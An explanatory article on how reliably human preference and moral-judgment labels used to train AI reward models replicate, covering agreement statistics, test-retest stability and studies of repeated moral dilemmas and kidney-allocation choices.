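# How well human preference and moral judgment labels used in AI training replicate

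## Human judgments as training labels, and the ways to repeat them

Companies that build AI systems train them partly on human judgments. A person reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one, or reads a request and scores how harmful it would be to grant it. Each recorded judgment of an item is a label, and the people who provide labels, mostly for pay, are annotators. A label replicates if someone collects it again and gets the same answer. Developers' ordinary data seldom allow this check. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels record no real preference, and they note that in the most widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice. The evidence therefore comes largely from the few datasets that happen to contain repeats and from experiments designed to test replication.

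### From a judgment to a training signal

These labels became important through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the technique into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would be more likely to prefer. Third, they have the language model answer new prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts and used 31,000 in the final step. That step needs no annotators, so if the reward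 model has learned an accidental pattern from the labels, it will apply that pattern to text that no person has judged.

To collect labels, developers typically sample prompts, have a model write two or more answers to each, and show them to annotators side by side. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that annotators usually compare two outputs, though some teams showed four or as many as nine. Almost all the teams used crowdworkers, recruited through marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI. Most gave the annotator no way to reject both answers. Some let annotators grade the strength of a preference, but developers commonly discard the grade. Lambert reports that one early Anthropic interface had an eight-point scale, but the training used only which answer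 the annotator preferred. Slight and strong preferences therefore become the same label, although one would expect a slight preference to flip far more easily if the question were asked again.

To fit the reward model, developers need an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

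Suppose A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 1.1 and exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, so the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 0.75. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the gap. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.95 when A leads by 3.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a pair has many labels and a quarter of them go to B, the gap settles at 1.1, because at that gap one label for B shifts the scores as much as three labels for A shift them the other way. If the pair has only one label, its own data doesn't limit the gap, and the reward model can learn that the choice was close only from similar items.

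Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer has a 75 per cent chance of being preferred, two independent judgments of the pair should match only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). One label that fails to replicate is therefore not evidence against the model. The formula doesn't specify whether a quarter of people consistently prefer the other answer or everyone prefers it a quarter of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as a proxy for whatever aspects of the answer the annotator happened to use.

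### A comparison, a harm rating and a kidney

A preference label compares a model's own responses. Lambert illustrates differences in style with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt reply tells them that they will be fine and should practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply acknowledges the stress, then suggests doing one practice run, choosing the one or two most important points, and resting. The annotator's label would be "warm" or "blunt", depending on which reply they prefer. Neither reply is incorrect, and the preferred one only has to be better than the other.

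A moral judgment label records an annotator's view of what is right, acceptable, harmful or deserving of priority. In PluriHarms, one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues analyse, annotators rate the harm of prompts from 0 to 100. One prompt asks for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms. Other moral items ask for a choice. In an invented but typical example, the annotator decides whether a hospital should give its only available kidney to a patient of 30 who has waited one year or a patient of 60 who has waited five.

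### Where developers still use human labels

Machines now do some of this work. Where possible, developers prefer to have a program check the result, for example by matching a mathematical answer or running tests on code, and the score comes out the same every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly is not. When a program can't check the result, a developer can ask another AI model to compare responses. Lambert estimates that this costs under a cent per judgment, while a human judgment costs a dollar and sometimes more than ten. The difference partly explains why developers rarely pay for the same human judgment twice.

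AI developers still use human preference data, even though language models can also supply feedback. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a commercial advantage, and NVIDIA has trained several Nemotron models on a mixture of human preferences from Scale AI and feedback from language models.

The developers' own documents give little detail about preference labels. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text, and adds that the company may train on chats that users have flagged with the thumbs buttons. It does not specify whether people or models produced the preference data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers material that the company made with vendors and experienced professionals, users' interactions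 with its products, and synthetic data from its earlier models, but has no entry for preference labels. Human judgment plainly still enters the newest systems, but outsiders cannot work out how much, and they cannot repeat the data collection. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind them, let alone a closed one.

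### Four ways to ask again

Take the panicking presenter, and suppose that an annotator chose the warm reply in March.

The most direct way to repeat a judgment is to show an annotator the same pair of replies some weeks later. Test-retest agreement is how often people give the same label both times. If she picks the other reply the second time, a difference of taste between people cannot be the cause. She has wavered, misread the item once, or changed her mind. The interval matters because after ten minutes she may remember what she clicked.

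The developer can also give the pair to another annotator from the same pool, with the same instructions. Agreement between annotators, usually corrected for chance, is called inter-rater reliability. If the second annotator prefers the blunt reply, the two may have different tastes, or either might choose differently if asked again, and two labels are not enough to tell which.

It takes more work to repeat the whole collection, with new annotators or at a later date. Suppose seven in ten annotators chose the warm reply in March and six in ten choose it in September. The majority preference is the same, even though two annotators picked at random, one from each group, could easily disagree. A larger gap might reflect a different vendor, a different mix of recruits, or a change in taste over the six months, such as people growing tired of effusive chatbots. Researchers call the chance-corrected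 agreement between annotators across the two collections cross-replication reliability.

Finally, the developer can keep the item and change the instrument, meaning the wording, scale, order, layout and instructions used to collect the label. For example, the developer can move the blunt reply to the left of the screen, or have annotators rate each reply from 1 to 5 on its own and use the ratings to determine which reply they prefer. Direct comparison and separate ratings are both legitimate ways to produce a preference label, but they may produce different labels. Changing the wording is trickier because it counts as a repetition only if both wordings mean the same thing, which someone has to judge.

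These checks can come out very differently on a single item. Imagine three large pools of annotators, in each of which 75 per cent choose the warm reply when it stands on the left. In the wavering pool, every person picks it three times in four. In the divided pool, three quarters of the people always pick it and the rest never do. In the left-leaning pool, half pick whatever is on the left, a quarter always want the warm reply and a quarter always want the blunt one. Simple arithmetic gives the results:

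| Pool | Same person, same label twice | Two people agree | Warm reply's share in a new collection | Its share with the replies swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Divided | 100% | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Left-leaning | 100% | 62.5% | 75% | 25% |

A reward model trained on the original layout would receive the same signal from all three pools. The pools also show the same agreement between annotators and would produce the same result if all the labels were collected again. A researcher would have to return to the same people to identify those who waver, and swap the positions of the replies to discover that the majority in the pool that favors the left-hand reply results from the layout.

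### Reliability, validity and disagreement

The left-leaning pool passes a retest perfectly, but a retest only establishes reliability, which is whether a label comes back the same. A highly reliable label can still have little validity, which is how well it measures what the developer intended.

Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as "informative", another as "emotionally supportive" and a third as "actionable". Someone who always reads it as "informative", and who finds more usable advice in the blunt reply, will choose that reply in March, in September and under any layout. If the developer wanted to know which reply would better comfort a frightened person, these consistent labels don't measure that. Repeating the question won't reveal the mismatch. To find it, a researcher has to interview annotators about how they understood the criterion,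 or test statistically whether groups of annotators respond differently to particular items in a way that their general standards do not explain.

The same distinction applies to AI judges. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. If that is right, AI labels will do better on any test of repetition, but the test won't detect bias, their main fault. This is a practitioner's generalisation, though, and the left-leaning annotators show that human labels can be biased too.

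Annotators can disagree even when their labels are reliable and valid. Suppose one annotator gives the kidney to the patient of 30, who has more years to gain, and another gives it to the patient who has waited five years. If each would give the same answer next month, both labels are reliable, and both may be valid measurements of what these people think is right. Their agreement score would still be as low as if they had guessed. Kirk and colleagues found that work on human feedback often assumed that preferences are stable, universal and objective, which would make any such split an error. What the developer should do next depends on the cause of the split. If the annotators hold different values, a single majority label suppresses one side, and Ghafouri and colleagues think that training separate or personalised reward models may be appropriate. If the annotators only read the question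 differently, the developer should write a clearer one.

### Why the same person gives two answers

Psychologists and political scientists found that people's answers were unstable long before anyone trained a chatbot. Two of their explanations recur in the literature on labels, and both appear in the review by Ghafouri and colleagues. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found only low correlations between the answers people gave to the same political questions at different times. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion to report and were giving "non-attitudes", answers they produced because somebody had asked. Later survey researchers added that respondents do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the distribution of answers shifts sharply when "I don't know" is an option. Most of the comparison tasks that Kirk and colleagues reviewed did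 not offer that option.

The other explanation is that people care about the matter but have no ranking in mind until they are asked, when they build one from whatever considerations they are then aware of. Paul Slovic described such constructed preferences in 1995. The classic demonstration is a 1971 report by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic on preference reversals, in which people choose A over B when they see both but give B a higher number when they value each separately. This is a problem for annotation because direct choices and separate ratings are the two standard ways of collecting preference labels.

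A person with no view on the two replies should answer more or less at random each time they are asked. A person who constructs a view should answer more consistently while the instrument stays the same, but may be expected to change their answer when a new layout or wording brings other considerations to mind. The two cases overlap in real data, and Ghafouri and colleagues sort actual ratings into these categories partly by judging whether the content gave anyone something to have a view about.

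They also acknowledge that the comparison with opinion surveys is limited. Choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than taking a position on an abstract policy, and where one answer is clearly better, most annotators probably do have a stable preference. Even an annotator who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on, provided that the other 25 per cent of choices don't just depend on the layout. Inattention could also explain the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass a check on one item and skim the next.

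## Measures of agreement, stability and replication

Researchers use a few statistics to summarise how well repeated labels match. These differ in which labels are compared and in the score a person would get by guessing. Many misreadings come from overlooking the score expected from guessing.

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two labels match. The labels may come from one person on two days, from two people in one collection, or from two collections. With more than two annotators, the researcher averages over every pair of them. If x of n annotators choose answer A and the other y choose B, the share of matching pairs is

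[x(x − 1) + y(y − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

so a vote of seven to three gives 48/90, or 53 per cent. The figure is easy to understand but flattering. Two people who click at random between two answers match half the time. Among three annotators with two options, at least two always match, so agreement can't fall below a third, a floor that Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, work out for any number of annotators.

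### Taking out luck

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, puts luck at zero and perfect agreement at one:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Kappa is (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own proportions of A and B but assigned the labels without looking at the items. Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of answers and each chooses A for half of them. They would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the pairs. If they actually agree on 63 pairs, kappa is (0.63 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.26, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Preference labels tend to be balanced like this if the developer randomizes which answer appears as A.

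P_e is derived from an assumption about what careless annotators would do rather than observed, and other coefficients rest on other assumptions. Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa, which extends it to more than two annotators, pool all annotators' labels and use the overall proportions. If a strict annotator marks 80 of 100 requests as harmful and a lenient one marks 20, they can agree on at most 40 requests. Cohen's P_e is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so kappa is at most 0.12. With pooled proportions, P_e is 0.5 and the coefficient is at most −0.20. The pooled coefficient is lower because it counts the difference in strictness as disagreement, whereas Cohen's kappa accounts for that difference when calculating P_e.

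Kappa in its basic form also needs both annotators to label every item, and it makes every mismatch equally bad. Neither suits harm ratings from 0 to 100, where 70 and 72 are nearly the same judgment and where few annotators see every prompt. Krippendorff's alpha deals with both problems:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, usually as 0 for matching categories and 1 for different ones, or as the squared difference for ratings. Readers need to know this choice to interpret alpha, because it can change the result substantially. Suppose two annotators rate three prompts, giving 10 and 20 to the first, 50 and 40 to the second, and 90 and 90 to the third. The squared differences within prompts average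 67, while those between all pairs of the six ratings average 2,320, so alpha is 0.97. Treating the same ratings as unordered categories would give an alpha of 0.29, because only one prompt received two identical ratings.

In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of these measures, James (2026) equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and unordered categories. This is slightly imprecise, because alpha pools the annotators' proportions, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own. Menzner and Leidner show that for yes-or-no labels, alpha differs from the pooled coefficient only by a small-sample correction.

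With short rating scales, some teams also report near agreement, the share of ratings within one point of each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, reports it alongside alpha for annotators who rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Two people picking at random from five points would land within one point of each other 52 per cent of the time, so near agreement needs a correction for chance even more than exact agreement does.

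### When nearly every label is the same

Suppose two annotators screen 100 requests and each marks five as harmful, with no overlap. They agree on the other 90 requests, but the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. Researchers call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, although the low score seems fair here because the annotators did not agree on a single harmful request.

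In other cases the low score results from how kappa is calculated. If one annotator marks everything harmless and the other marks 98 of 100 requests harmless, they agree on 98 per cent of requests. But P_e is 1 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02, which is also 0.98, so kappa is zero. It is zero whenever exactly one annotator in a pair gives every item the same label. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media commentary, where kappa was 0.000 in subsets in which one of the two annotators used only the dominant label. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, nearly all with the same score, and kappa was again 0.00. The items in these cases varied too little to show whether the annotators could tell one kind from the other, so a kappa of zero isn't evidence that they were guessing.

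Two common alternatives lower the luck term. Gwet's AC1 replaces it with 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of one label, and PABAK fixes it at 0.5. For the annotators who never flagged the same request, AC1 is 0.89 and PABAK is 0.80. Both scores are high even though the annotators matched slightly less often than luck would predict. Menzner and Leidner warn that both coefficients can be positive even when people label independently of each other from the same skewed proportions. They advise researchers to choose the main coefficient before seeing the results and to report it with the raw agreement and the share of each label. Agreement on the rare label, which is zero in this example, is also worth computing separately.

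### One person, two occasions

All of these coefficients work equally well when both labels come from one person, but retests of preference labels often report the plain percentage. To interpret that percentage, take an annotator who wavers, picking A with probability p each time, independently of her earlier answers. As in the wavering pool, her test-retest agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated choices between chatbot responses after three days and favoured the same response in 68 per cent of comparisons. The formula gives this rate when p = 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This describes an annotator who prefers one response but picks the other one time in five. The fit is only rough, because the study's scale included "about the same", and a person who changed to that answer on the repeat had not chosen the opposite response.

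The 68 per cent also fits a different kind of annotator. Suppose she has a firm view on 36 per cent of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 64 per cent. Her agreement with herself is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is also 0.68. This is closer to Converse's non-attitudes. Collecting more labels on every pair would help with the first annotator, but with the second it would be better to find the pairs on which she has no view and drop them. A third presentation wouldn't distinguish the two, because both would give three identical answers 52 per cent of the time. With four presentations the figures are 41 per cent for the first and 44 per cent for the second, and the difference becomes obvious only with about ten (11 and 36 per cent). A study with a single retest can therefore measure how much people waver, but not whether they waver a little on every pair or answer some pairs at random.

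If she remembers her earlier answer and repeats it to be consistent, agreement will be higher than her underlying preference justifies.

For ratings, researchers usually report a test-retest correlation. Pearson's version, for first ratings x and second ratings y with means x̄ and ȳ, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

If someone rates the harm of three prompts at 20, 40 and 60 in March and at 40, 60 and 80 in September, Pearson's r is 1 even though every rating rose by 20 points. A model that refuses any prompt rated above 50 would refuse one prompt based on the March ratings and two based on the September ratings. Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences is 0.55, because it counts the shift as disagreement. Correlation is an adequate measure for a reward model that only has to rank answers, but not for a model that applies a fixed threshold.

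A correlation also depends on the mix of items. If the prompts range from cake recipes to reactor sabotage, an annotator whose ratings vary erratically by ten points either way will still have a high correlation. The same annotator would have a much lower correlation on fifty borderline prompts.

### Response stability and its high floor

Researchers who ask the same question many times need a measure for more than two answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions and asked each time who should get the only organ. Their measure is response stability:

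response stability = number of times the person gave their most frequent answer / number of times they saw the item

Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80 per cent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula in a larger study.

In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, average stability was roughly 86 per cent for two of the contested choices, meaning that about 14 per cent of answers departed from the person's usual one. The share of labels that would change on a retest is higher, because a retest compares two single answers and either may be the unusual one. If everybody had a stability of exactly 86 per cent, two answers drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24 per cent of the time. Stability varied between people, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, which lowers the estimate to 2 ×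 (0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14²), or about 20 per cent. A developer who collects one label per person can therefore expect a repeat label to differ about a fifth of the time on such items.

Stability has another awkward property. With two options, a person's most frequent answer accounts for at least half of their answers by definition, and usually for more than half even if they are guessing. Consider someone who tosses a coin at each of two presentations. Half the time the tosses match and stability is 100 per cent; the other half they differ and it is 50 per cent. The average is 75 per cent. For an even number n of presentations, the coin-flipper's average is

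1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to pick half of n things. The floor drops as n grows:

| Presentations | Average stability of a coin-flipper | Average stability of someone who picks A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 6 | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 62% | 80% |
| 20 | 59% | 80% |

In the study by Keswani and colleagues, each person saw a repeated scenario between six and ten times, depending on how many sessions they completed. In the second experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, the number went up to twenty. A stability of 75 per cent would be a clear sign of a leaning in either study, but random answers produce the same score on average when a scenario is shown only twice. Scores based on different numbers of repeats therefore shouldn't go side by side in a table. The share of matching pairs among a person's answers avoids this problem, because someone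 who answers by coin flip averages 50 per cent however many times they are asked. It is calculated with the formula for percentage agreement, using occasions in place of annotators.

Response stability also ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chooses the older patient five times and then the younger patient five times may have changed their mind, while someone who alternates between the two may be confused, but both score 50 per cent. To look for changes of mind, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 invented comparisons, and corrected the match rate for chance agreement, as kappa does. They call the result model stability.

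A model fitted to 60 choices is imprecise, so even a consistent person can't be expected to score 100 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues, who used the uncorrected match rate, measured this effect by simulating respondents who applied one fixed rule without error. Models from different sessions agreed only 88 to 90 per cent of the time on average, which is the sensible benchmark for a real person.

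### The reliability of a combined label

Developers who collect several labels per item often average them. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that the reliability of the average is then the relevant measure, and that researchers who report only agreement between single annotators understate the reliability of their data. They define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two collections of labels after combining the k labels for each item in each collection.

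Wong and Paritosh measured agreement directly by collecting two sets of ratings for WordSim-353, an old benchmark of 353 word pairs that people rate for similarity. Each set had 13 ratings per pair. Alpha between the two sets was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13.

A researcher with only one collection can imitate a second by resampling the ratings within each item, a technique known as bootstrapping, which gave 0.943. The other route is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. If that share is R for a single rating, the remaining 1 − R is noise, and averaging k independent ratings divides the noise by k. The reliability of the average is then R / [R + (1 − R)/k], which rearranges into the Spearman-Brown formula:

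R_k = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) note in *Cross-replication Reliability* that kappa equals the ordinary correlation for balanced two-way choices, so the 0.26 from the two annotators above can go into the formula. The resulting reliability is 5 × 0.26 / (1 + 4 × 0.26) = 0.64 for five annotators and 0.78 for ten. Another ten add only about 0.10. When Wong and Paritosh applied the formula to two ratings per item for the word pairs, its predictions stayed close to the measured reliability up to 13 ratings. The formula also fits the results in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine annotators' ratings correlate at 0.967 on average and the reliability of their mean is 0.996.

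Average ratings can replicate well even when individual raters agree little. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) had groups of 15 people judge which concepts were relevant to news videos, and repeated the task months later. Alpha within a collection was only 0.25 to 0.44, but the items' average scores correlated at 0.85 or more across collections. With those alphas, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts correlations of 0.83 to 0.92 for averages of 15 ratings.

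These gains apply to averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, which can be far less reliable. In a hypothetical dataset where everybody agrees on 26 per cent of the pairs and is evenly split on the rest, two annotators match 63 per cent of the time, so kappa is again 0.26. With five annotators, the share who choose A has a reliability of 0.64, as the formula predicts, because it separates the pairs with consensus from the pairs without. If the developer keeps only the majority label, chance still decides the evenly split pairs, however many people vote. Two such sets of majority labels still match 63 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.26, so a developer who pays for five labels per pair and keeps only the majority may get no more reliability than from a single label.

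The formula also requires that annotators be interchangeable and that their errors be independent. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came largely from annotators' stable tendencies, and particular pairs consistently sided with or against each other. If a vendor happens to recruit five like-minded people, their average will be very reproducible among similar annotators but may poorly predict the average of a different group. Shared errors, such as a habit of choosing whatever is on the left, increase agreement and so inflate the formula's reliability estimate.

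A researcher computes split-half reliability by randomly dividing the labels into two halves, deriving the aggregate result from each and correlating the two results. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset of preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, it was 0.966 when the advertisements carried no label and 0.975 when they did. This is good evidence that the aggregate preferences do not depend heavily on which of these annotators were included. However, both halves come from the same recruitment and screening, so this measure also cannot show what would change if the data were collected again.

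### Judging agreement against a replication

Researchers often judge kappa values by a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Journals have commonly expected at least 0.6, and agreement on most subjective labels falls below that. Wong and colleagues put typical values at 0.2 to 0.4 for judgments of toxicity and 0.3 to 0.5 for evaluations of user preference.

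A fixed cut-off is misleading because the coefficient depends on both the quality of the annotators' work and the nature of the question. If every pair in a dataset split people three to one, like the divided pool, with A and B favoured equally often, kappa between people would be only 0.25 even if everyone would give the same answers again. The developer could raise it to 0.6 only by getting some annotators to report preferences they don't hold, or by throwing out pairs on which people differ. Skewed labels and vague instructions also lower the coefficient, and its value alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

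Wong and colleagues propose repeating the collection on the same items, with some condition changed, and using the repetition as the yardstick. For this they extended kappa to pairs of labels that come from different collections, X and Y:

κ_x = 1 − d_o(X, Y) / d_e(X, Y)

Cross-replication reliability compares two averages, d_o and d_e, of the disagreement between labels from collections X and Y. The term d_o is the average disagreement when every label from X is compared with every label from Y for the same item. The term d_e is the average when the two labels may belong to any two items. With one label per item in each collection and unordered categories, the measure reduces to Cohen's kappa, with each collection treated as an annotator. It builds on Cohen's kappa because kappa allows the two collections to have different proportions of each label, as one would expect after a deliberate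 change of annotators.

Annotators who disagree among themselves will also disagree with outsiders, so a low κ_x doesn't by itself mean that the second collection came out differently. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues divide by the geometric mean of the reliabilities within the collections:

normalised κ_x = κ_x / √(IRR_X × IRR_Y)

In a perfect replication, κ_x is the same as the reliability within each collection, and the normalised value is 1 even if that reliability is poor. They tried the measures on four million judgments of which emotions people's faces showed in short videos, from annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Three results show how the figures work together:

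| Emotion and cities compared | Reliability within each city | κ_x | Normalised κ_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

On the Landis-Koch scale, agreement is very low for awe and respectable for contentment. The replication suggests nearly the opposite ranking. Annotators in Mexico City and Budapest find awe hard to spot, but what little they agree on is mostly the same in both cities. For contentment, annotators agree with others in their own city but not at all with those in the other, which could not have been discovered from either collection alone.

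Repeating the same items also helps with skew, because a rare label is then rare in both collections and lowers both the reliability within them and the agreement between them. Wong and colleagues caution that the behaviour of κ_x under heavy imbalance and its confidence intervals still need study. The normalised value is especially unstable when reliability is low, because it is divided by a small and uncertain number. If the reliability for awe in Mexico City had been 0.08 instead of 0.12, the normalised score would have risen from 0.69 to 0.84 even though agreement between the cities was unchanged.

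A high normalised score also applies only to the conditions that the researcher changed. If the researcher kept the layout the same, the left-leaning pool would score about 1.

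## The same people answering the same moral questions again

In three studies, researchers asked the same people the same moral questions more than once. One study used emergencies in which one death would save several lives, and the other two used choices between kidney patients. The studies aren't fully independent, because the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote all three. In each study, people repeated most of their answers. But within days they changed enough of them, mainly on the harder questions, that a developer who asked again would have trained on a noticeably different set of labels.

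### Six dilemmas, one week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, recruited people from Britain and the United States through Prolific, an online panel, and gave them six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to cause one death so that others can live. Rehren's master's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), gives the full wording. In Gas, a visitor to a chemical plant can push a switch that diverts poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. In Transplant, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient during routine surgery and use the organs to save five others. The other four involve luring a shark towards a lone swimmer, pushing a man in front of a runaway railroad car, cutting a fellow hostage's throat, and smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding.

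Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas in the same order. The researchers had changed the characters' names so that people would be less likely to remember the stories. These are the results for the 288 people who passed an attention check in both weeks:

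| Dilemma | Correlation between weeks | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition (the hostage) | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

Many of the changed ratings would still give the same yes-or-no label, since someone who moves from 6 to 7 still thinks the agent shouldn't act. But the 14 per cent who crossed the midpoint moved by 3.6 points on average, about half the scale, so most of them didn't just go from a weak yes to a weak no. Another 11 per cent moved onto "Neither" or off it. A developer who recorded only "should", "should not" or "neither" would therefore have seen a quarter of the labels change after a week.

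Transplant has the second-lowest correlation in the table but also the fewest reversals. This is probably because most people refuse to kill the patient, and correlations tend to be low when participants' answers vary little. For training labels, the share of people who changed sides is more useful than the correlation.

The reversals were also spread thinly across participants. If everyone had the same 14 per cent chance of reversing on each dilemma, 40 per cent of people would reverse on none of the six, 40 per cent on one and 16 per cent on two. The actual figures were 46, 33 and 16 per cent. If a few erratic respondents had made most of the reversals, the pattern would have been very different, so a developer couldn't have fixed the problem by removing a few bad annotators.

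Rehren expected people to answer sacrificial dilemmas less consistently than other moral questions because the dilemmas are deliberately hard. He compared them with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how far people agree with general statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. Its retest correlations after about a month were 0.46 to 0.75 in one dataset and 0.68 to 0.82 in another. A newer questionnaire that treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation did somewhat better, at 0.66 to 0.87. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong add two older instruments from the study of moral development, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.72. People answered the dilemmas about as consistently as they answered these other measures, although the studies used different people, scales and intervals, and a score that combines several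 answers should be steadier than a single rating.

In a dataset of 127 people who answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire twice, two and a half years apart, between 13 and 20 per cent crossed the midpoint, depending on the type of statement. That is about the same as the reversal rate for the dilemmas after one week. If people's moral views were drifting steadily, we would expect far more reversals after two and a half years. The comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that most of the inconsistency is already present after a few days.

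### Did people change their minds for a reason?

A changed label isn't a fault if the person has thought the matter over and reached a better view. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this possibility by bringing participants back for a third week, when 241 remained. They reasoned that a considered change should last. But people who had reversed their judgment of a dilemma between the first two weeks were much more likely than others to reverse it again (odds ratio 4.9).

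A regression in Rehren's thesis can be used to estimate how much of the change was temporary. It relates the change in rating between the first two weeks to the change between the last two. The slope was −0.39, so people whose ratings had gone up tended to come back down. Suppose that each rating is a fixed view plus fresh noise every week. An unusually high second rating then makes the first change larger and the second smaller, and the slope is −0.5. If every change lasted and the next one was unrelated to it, the slope would be 0. On this simple model, a slope of −0.39 means that nearly four fifths (0.39/0.5) of the variation in the changes was temporary. The Moral Foundations data give a slope of −0.32 and a temporary share of about two thirds, but those rounds were at least a year apart, so slow changes of view would have had more time to accumulate.

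The participants' own accounts also suggest that reasons don't explain most of the changes. About 16 per cent said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind on at least one. They made 17 per cent of all the changes in ratings between the first two weeks and 19 per cent of the reversals, so they changed their answers hardly more often than everyone else. Scores for open-mindedness and reflectiveness didn't reliably predict who would change either. People are poor judges of their own reasoning, and one of the scales had low internal consistency, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong don't claim to have ruled reasons out. But if reasons do explain most of the changes, they must be hard to detect in three different ways.

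### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between two kidney patients, a decision closer to one that an AI system might help to make. Their studies were small, with fewer than 50 participants according to Keswani and colleagues. In the second study, people gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time on uncontroversial pairs of patients and 86 to 88 per cent on controversial ones. Across the studies, people departed from their usual answer on controversial pairs around 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average.

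These percentages aren't directly comparable with the reversal rate for the dilemmas. A stability of 86 per cent corresponds to about a fifth of labels changing on a retest, so contested kidney choices were, if anything, less repeatable than answers to the dilemmas. The kidney participants also could not avoid choosing by answering "Neither".

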